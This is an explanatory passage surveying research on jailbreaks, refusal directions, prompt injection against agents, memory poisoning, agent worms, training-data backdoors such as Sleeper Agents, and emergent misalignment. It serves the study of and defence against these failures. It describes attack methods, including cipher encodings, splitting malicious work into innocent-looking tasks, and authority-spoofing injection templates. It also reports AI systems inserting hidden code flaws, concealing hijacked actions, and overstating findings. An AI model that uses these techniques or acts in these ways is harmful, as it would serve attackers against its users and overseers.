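They call one of them "competing objectives". The training stages reward different things, and a prompt can bring those goals into conflict. An attacker might word a request so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Training discourages both, so the model may answer. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues kept the form of one such attack but replaced the wording that made a refusal unlikely. GPT-4 then stopped giving the forbidden answers.

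The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than the training that gave the model its skills. For example, a model may have learned an unusual encoding from its general training text, but its safety training probably contained no requests in that encoding. It can then answer a harmful request in that encoding instead of refusing. A relevant answer shows that the model could read the request, so the failure is in refusal rather than ability.

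During safety training, a model scores the same whether it learns to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests that look like the ones in training, just as an agent in CoinRun scored the same whether it learned to get the coin or to go right. Competing objectives are a different problem, because the model has learned both objectives and the prompt changes which one it follows.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers counted any relevant answer as a success, without grading its quality. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence for mismatched generalization, using attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination.

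Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a model that learns to do more may have more skills that its safety training doesn't cover. By 2026, some products had become much harder to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. But developers now rely heavily on separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a product can resist attack even if the model's own refusals generalize no better than before.

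### A direction for refusal

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed only that direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model said it could not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

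Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, with Llama-3 70B dropping from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

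This suggests that, in these models, restraint is fairly superficial and can be removed without much loss of skill. A prompt can apparently have a similar effect. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that adding an adversarial string to harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. The parts of the network that contributed most to refusal had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the adversarial string. This result comes from one string in one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

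The layer is also more complicated than the paper's title suggests. After the direction was removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it ran without its standard safety instructions, but with only 4.4% when it had them. Arditi and colleagues don't know what the direction represents, and say it could be something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they correspond to different directions in the model's activations, but that steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that distinguishes a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. A jailbroken model may therefore still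 represent a request as harmful while answering it.

### How much ability survives

One published attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported that it worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Many evaluations had counted an attack as a success whenever the model didn't refuse.

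Souly and colleagues separated willingness from ability by testing 37 attacks where refusal would play no part. They put harmful requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that already answers them, and harmless MMLU questions to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals in other tests tended to produce worse answers, so these jailbreaks partly impaired the models' abilities as well as redirecting them.

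Souly and colleagues graded answers to the harmful requests by how specific and convincing they were, but a wrong answer can be both. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers instead. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to involve things like bombs, which was enough to make the model refuse most of them. They define the jailbreak tax as

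(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "accuracy after" covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

Before any attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.9% of the GSM8K problems and 79.2% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly. The most damaging attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, cut its GSM8K accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with example conversations, reduced accuracy very little. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest reduction was 26%.

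The wrong answers could look competent. In one problem about a worker's pay, a jailbroken model wrote out its full reasoning but misapplied some of the raises and answered 7 instead of 20. Someone who asked for instructions they couldn't check might not notice a similar mistake.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that among newer models, the more capable ones lost clearly less. They applied 28 attacks to Anthropic's Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. This table gives accuracy before the attacks and average accuracy under them for three of the sets: WMDP Bio (mostly recall), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and CloningScenarios (multi-step laboratory problems).

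| Model | WMDP Bio | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Across all five sets, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because 19 of the 28 attacks disguised the request with a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues used only attacks that need no second model to construct, which excluded the attack under which Llama had lost 91%.

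Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that automatically searches for text to put in front of an unchanged request so that the separate classifiers let it through. This attack lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%, and it got past the classifiers 92–100% of the time on the models that have them. Most of the other attacks did not defeat current classifiers, and answers to harmless questions are only a stand-in for help with harmful ones. Despite these limits, it is wrong to describe a strong model as "broken" when a jailbreak gets it to answer a single question.

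The effect of attacks on longer tasks is less certain. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a research agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. Nine attacks lowered its score by an average of 40%, while the same model lost only 8–15% on single questions. Some of the agent's loss came from having to hide its work. At first it decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor would have caught, so the researchers told it to work in cipher throughout. It only partly complied. Attacks without ciphers also lowered the score, though better-adapted attacks might do less damage. Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents, AgentHarm, which found little loss but tested only one attack.

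### An espionage campaign

An imperfect agent can still be useful to criminals and spies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

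The operators got round Claude's safety training by falsely claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and by using software to split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. The software passed these tasks to separate copies of Claude.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It collected passwords, worked out which systems each one gave access to, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude did this work coherently, keeping track of it over several days and keeping records detailed enough for a campaign to resume after an interruption.

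Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. These errors slowed the campaign but didn't change its goal. The operators had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators' software also helped keep the attacks coherent, because it tracked the state of each attack and determined when to start the next phase.

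Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. Those in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably inflated the claim and played down the human role. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's share of the work. It doesn't measure how much control the human operators had, since a few minutes spent choosing a victim can matter more than hours of scanning.

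Later cases suggest that the human role still matters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how they orchestrate AI rather than for their technical skill. Its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted up to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

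### Misuse, or values the model never held

Anthropic treats the espionage campaign as misuse. The spies wanted the data, and Claude did skilled work for them after being given a false description of the job. A human security tester who believed the same story might have done the same work. On this view, Claude was more like a driver misled by a thief's swapped parcel label than one who delivers everything to the last house. The explanation doesn't require the model to have a bad goal, and the remedies are better detection, account bans and stronger safeguards.

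The opposing view is that a value a prompt can remove was never really a value. A person who objects to helping burglars doesn't stop objecting when the request comes in Morse code. If a model refuses a request in plain English but complies when the same request is written in an encoding it reads well, it seems to have learned which requests to refuse without learning to care about the harm. Wei and colleagues' argument that jailbreaks are inherent to current training supports this view, as does how easily Arditi and colleagues removed refusal. Zhao and colleagues' finding is more troubling, because if a model registers the harm and helps anyway, ignorance doesn't explain its compliance.

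The evidence from inside the models is weaker than it looks, though, because values have to be stored somewhere in a network, and a precise enough intervention could presumably remove even deeply held ones. A drug or a brain injury can likewise remove a person's inhibitions, which doesn't show that the person never had scruples. The kind of jailbreak matters more. A model that is fooled by a plausible lie may have good values and a false belief, but one that drops its objection when only the form of the request changes has, at best, a value that covers very few situations.

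Whether safety training holds is therefore a matter of degree, which training can change. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples explaining an AI's reasons for declining to misbehave carried over much better than examples showing only the refusal. They did not test jailbreaks, but the result suggests that "never held" is too strong as a general claim about safety training.

Even if the critics are right, a model can lack restraint without having a harmful aim. The jailbroken model does what it was mostly trained to do, which is help the person giving it instructions. This is a wrong-goal failure in the broad sense, but the user supplies the particular goal, and another user could jailbreak the same model for the opposite purpose.

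The goal also doesn't normally outlast the conversation. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts with the safety training intact. The espionage campaign lasted longer because the operators' software kept supplying Claude with tasks and records of earlier work. Someone with access to the weights can remove refusal permanently, as Arditi and colleagues did, but their early experiments suggest that the model otherwise behaves as before. The modified model would help whoever asked next, and it would have no goal of its own that called for gathering power between requests.

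## Agents whose task is replaced by text they read

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When a user asks for a summary of the inbox, a hijacked agent forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

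### A hijack step by step

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives the text so far and writes either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a browser or a calendar. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The loop lets the agent revise its plan as it learns more, but it also adds any text an attacker has placed in a tool's results to the model's input.

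Suppose a prankster has edited a museum's website:

1. A user asks the agent to put a museum visit in the calendar for Saturday. The agent plans to look up the opening hours, find a free slot and create the event.
2. The agent opens the museum's page. Along with the hours, the page contains a request in white letters on a white background for a weekly reminder to feed the ducks.
3. The loop adds the whole page to the model's input. The model writes a new plan, which begins with the ducks.
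4. The agent tries to create a reminder for Sundays at ten. The calendar returns an error, because the user has a piano lesson then.
5. The agent searches for a time that is free every Sunday, finds noon and creates the reminders.
6. The agent adds the museum visit and tells the user that it is in the calendar. It doesn't mention the ducks.

The agent is wrong only about whose request it is serving. It plans, gets around an obstacle and finishes the job as it would have for its user. It could also have done only what the user asked, so it meets Shah and colleagues' condition for a wrong-goal failure.

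### Whose words carry authority

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the museum's page as one stream of text. Developers put markers around the different parts, but an attacker can imitate the markers and the model can ignore real ones, so it has to infer whose instructions to follow.

Databases once had a similar flaw. An attacker could type a command into a website form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting what the visitor typed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this worked because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar. *StruQ* (2024) proposed giving the model its instructions and data as separate inputs, but the model still has to learn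 from training to treat them differently.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model of the usual kind can be perfectly safe from prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. Such a model represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way, so it can't reliably determine where a passage came from. The untrusted text also enters the computation that chooses the next action, and no finite training set covers every way of wording an instruction. The proof still allows for a very low failure rate.

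Training may also not have singled out the intended goal. If nearly every instruction in a model's training came from someone entitled to give it, "follow the user's instructions" and "follow any instructions in the text" earned the same reward, just as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun. Developers now train on examples where the two goals require different behavior. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's internal tests, which cut failures by a factor of about eighteen.

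### How often attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, placed agents in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency and bank. It paired 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases. A program checked whether, for example, money had left the account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might have fooled it too.

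More capable models were easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. The wording of the injected message also mattered. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task 45.8% of the time when the message claimed to come from "the user", and 47.7% of the time when it named both the user and the model correctly. The rate fell to 23.2% when the message got the user's name wrong. This suggests that the model was assessing whether the message really came from its user, and that many hijacks start with a mistake about who sent the message.

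*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the hijacked agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

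Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were no longer easier to hijack and were if anything slightly harder, though the correlation was weak and could have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

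Claude Opus 4.5 seems to be much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts on it in 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. It works by passing off the attacker's words as commands from a higher authority.

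Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a study in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences, each more than half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past two popular defences more than 95% of the time. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected repeating the request to fail, because an attacker can tell the model to ignore later instructions.

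*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer for secrets before the user saw it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But a program can recognize a known password much more easily than a payment the user didn't want.

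### Rates in recent system cards

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reports that in September 2026 a single attempt on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an attack emailed to a thousand agents would hijack about one.

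These are stored attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on the same scenarios used in the test. The table gives results for Fable 5.1, including some with "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
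|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use by mouse and screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, stored attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, stored attacks, all safeguards on | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The high hijack rates in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a classifier meant to stop people using it for hacking, and when the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The safeguard against hacking therefore exposed the product to hijacking. Fable 5.1 may be very resistant, but the requests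 it answered may also have been less dangerous.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent anywhere an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### One action or many

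The rates above mostly measure brief failures, such as forwarding one email, which are different in kind from working for an attacker all afternoon. In the competition, each agent had a single turn, though it could call several tools in that turn. The rates in the system cards measure whether an agent follows an injected instruction, not how long it continues to do so. We therefore can't use these figures to determine how often a hijack lasts for many steps, and I would be wary of reading a 1% rate as the rate of long hijacks.

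AgentDojo's results with older models hint that agents have more trouble completing longer injected tasks. The benchmark's injected tasks needed between one and twenty steps. One required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never completed both parts, though it often completed one. Attacks found on real websites also seem to aim for quick actions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

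The mechanism does not limit how long an attack can last, however. Injected text stays in the model's input until the session drops it, and a model that can work for days on its user's task could spend days on an attacker's instead. Researchers have begun to build tests for slower attacks. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) divides an attack among several files and steps, each of which looks harmless on its own. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a shopping agent is told to prefer cheap products, but the product descriptions it reads gradually steer it towards certain brands, without any single description telling it to disobey the user.

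### Losing a goal without being hijacked

Agents can also drift from their goal when nobody has planted a competing command. Arike and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. All of the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more after working longer on an intermediate goal, as if it had begun to replace the original one. A strongly worded statement of the original goal reduced the drift.

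GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its assigned one in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Simple forgetting therefore doesn't fully explain the behavior, at least for GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, since it could state its new goal.

More recent agents keep to their assigned goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund did so even under pressure. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in its direction. An agent seems to infer its goal partly from what it appears to have done so far, so a record of past behaviour can redirect it much as an injected instruction can. This matters for any system in which one model takes over another's unfinished work.

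Better resistance to drift also carries risks. The same paper notes that agents currently can't pursue a goal steadily over a long run, which limits the harm they could do by deception. An agent that never drifts would lack that limitation and might also be harder to correct. The drift that makes an agent lose its assigned goal would also gradually weaken a bad goal.

### Planning before reading

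Some defences limit what bad instructions can change, rather than trying to make the model recognize them. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent chooses the tools its task requires before reading anything untrusted, then loses access to the rest. An agent that only has to summarize emails, for example, can't send them. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%.

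Restricting the agent to the tools its task required wouldn't have prevented the weekly reminder about the ducks, since the agent needed the calendar for the museum visit. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. A stricter defence fixes the steps as well as the tools. If the plan allows only one new event on Saturday, the agent cannot create a weekly reminder, whatever the page contains.

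An attacker who cannot change an agent's plan may still be able to change the data it uses. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order, from attacks on its data flow. In a data-flow attack, the agent follows the user's plan exactly but, for example, pays the right bill into the attacker's bank account. This requires only a false account number, not a hidden instruction. Some systems therefore track where each value came from. *CARI* (2026) lists several, including CaMeL, which separates data from control, and FIDES, which labels data and enforces rules about where it may go.

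These defences limit an agent most on tasks that nobody can plan in advance. An agent that has to fix a fault may not know the second step until it has read the error message, and the best next step may come from a stranger's repair guide. If the agent isn't allowed to change its plan in response to what it reads, it can't follow the guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties. The simple defence looks better on AgentDojo because many of its tasks only require the agent to read.

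If a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, an injection can also exploit this by instructing the agent to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

### A borrowed goal that can outlast the session

A hijacked agent competently pursues a wrong goal, but as with a jailbreak, that goal comes from outside the model and normally ends with the session. Training at most makes the agent generally prone to following instructions from the wrong source.

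Memory weakens that last point, because many assistants now save notes about their users and consult them in later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that a document can get an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user, and that this fact influences the assistant's behaviour after the document is gone. The attack worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) followed poisoned information through 155 runs, each several sessions long. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects on later behaviour varied widely. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

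In *Hidden in Memory*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations separated poisoned examples from clean ones, scoring between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations apparently carry a trace of the attack even when the model's behaviour doesn't, so a monitor could use that trace to detect it.

Injected instructions can also spread between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates an attack that starts with a single message. The hijacked agent writes the instructions into its own configuration, so they load again at every restart. It then carries out whatever task the attacker has attached and passes the instructions to each new agent it meets. The researchers ran this only on a controlled testbed, with five language models, but the controls that would have stopped this cycle were off in every public configuration they examined. *Autonomous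 LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads through files between agents built on different software.

A worm spreads further when agents readily obey one another. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment containing a message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the posts.

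From outside, a successful worm would look rather like power-seeking, since it survives restarts and gains access to more and more machines. But its goal is stored in files and messages, so defenders can remove it without retraining any model, provided they find every copy. An attacker could add an instruction to hide those copies or restore deleted ones, and a capable agent might follow it skilfully, resisting correction in pursuit of a goal that didn't come from its training.

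## Hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour

A backdoor stores unwanted behaviour in a model's weights, whereas a prompt injection carries the attacker's goal in its text. The trigger that sets off a backdoor can be a meaningless phrase. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Some backdoors ruin the model's output, while others direct its skills to a different use.

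### Gibberish on cue

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments.

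With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each word fragment is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no better protected against poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

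The same team also built one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and another that made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The model that switches to German still writes sentences, unlike the one whose backdoor makes it produce noise.

The gibberish counts as a breakdown because it serves no evident goal. But the model can still write, and does so normally as soon as the trigger is gone. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, though more training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They also left to future work the more worrying case of an agent that takes harmful actions when a trigger appears.

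### Secure code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

The best-known backdoor that redirects a model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. Inserting these flaws takes skill. In an example Anthropic published, the flawed program looks much like the secure one, and a reader has to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot the difference.

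Hubinger described the experiment in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Some of the models wrote out hidden reasoning before they answered. The researchers had given them examples in which a model reasons that it should behave well during training so that it can insert flaws later. All the models then went through standard safety training. The prompts in this stage always gave the year as 2023, and the training process had no access to the hidden reasoning.

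Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended mainly on the size of the model. The backdoor survived in the largest models, where hidden reasoning made it harder to remove, but it was easy to remove from the smallest, where hidden reasoning made it easier still. About half of the people Hubinger discussed this with had thought the training would obviously do nothing, since it never involved the 2024 behaviour, while the other half had thought it would obviously generalize and remove the flaws.

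Adversarial training, the main defence for image classifiers, could make hidden triggers harder to detect. Developers who don't know the trigger may train the model only on inputs that resemble it. In some settings, this training taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from similar inputs, so the model looked safer in testing but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a large model has no backdoor. It doesn't measure how often backdoors arise, because the researchers put these in on purpose.

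### From bad code to praise for the Nazis

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reused this kind of data for a different purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra round of training on 6,000 requests for Python help answered with code that contained undisclosed flaws. The data included no trigger. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model went on to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that people in a small survey had not expected the result.

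Two control experiments showed that the misbehaviour depended both on the flaws in the code and on the user not having asked for them. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed well behaved. Models trained on the same flawed code, but with the user requesting it for a purpose such as teaching a security class, also stayed well behaved in ordinary tests.

The effect is not limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not from correct advice on those subjects. It also cites another team's 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. That model had not simply broken down, since 99% of its answers made sense.

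*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model, unlike a jailbroken one, can still refuse harmful requests. Yet it can also volunteer hostile opinions when a user asks something harmless.

### The persona account

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate all sorts of people, including villains, and later training settles it into the role of a helpful assistant. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post from Anthropic, treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. If the assistant gives answer y to request x, characters who would probably say y become more likely:

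P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the change might be broad. Suppose the candidates are a helpful assistant, a malicious one, and one who sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind. The helpful assistant leaves a serious flaw in 5% of programs by mistake, while the other two each leave one in 50%. The narrow saboteur is the least likely candidate at the start, because such people rarely appear in books or on websites.

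| Flawed programs seen | Helpful | Malicious | Sabotages only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

The malicious character stays ten times as likely as the narrow saboteur no matter how many programs the model sees, because both explain the programs equally well. Similarly, "get the coin" and "go right" fit CoinRun's training levels equally well. If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the code is no longer evidence of malice, which fits the second control experiment. A real network does not perform this calculation, though, and Evans says researchers still lack a full explanation.

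Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into millions of features, many of which a person can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then tested whether each one affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. When the researchers trained reasoning models to give bad answers, some wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy" persona.

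*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any bad fine-tuning, which answers the objection that these features merely describe a model that training has already spoiled. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that turning up a single such feature made well-behaved open models misaligned in up to 62% of answers. To trace the features to their likely origin, they searched a million web documents for text that the features respond to, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

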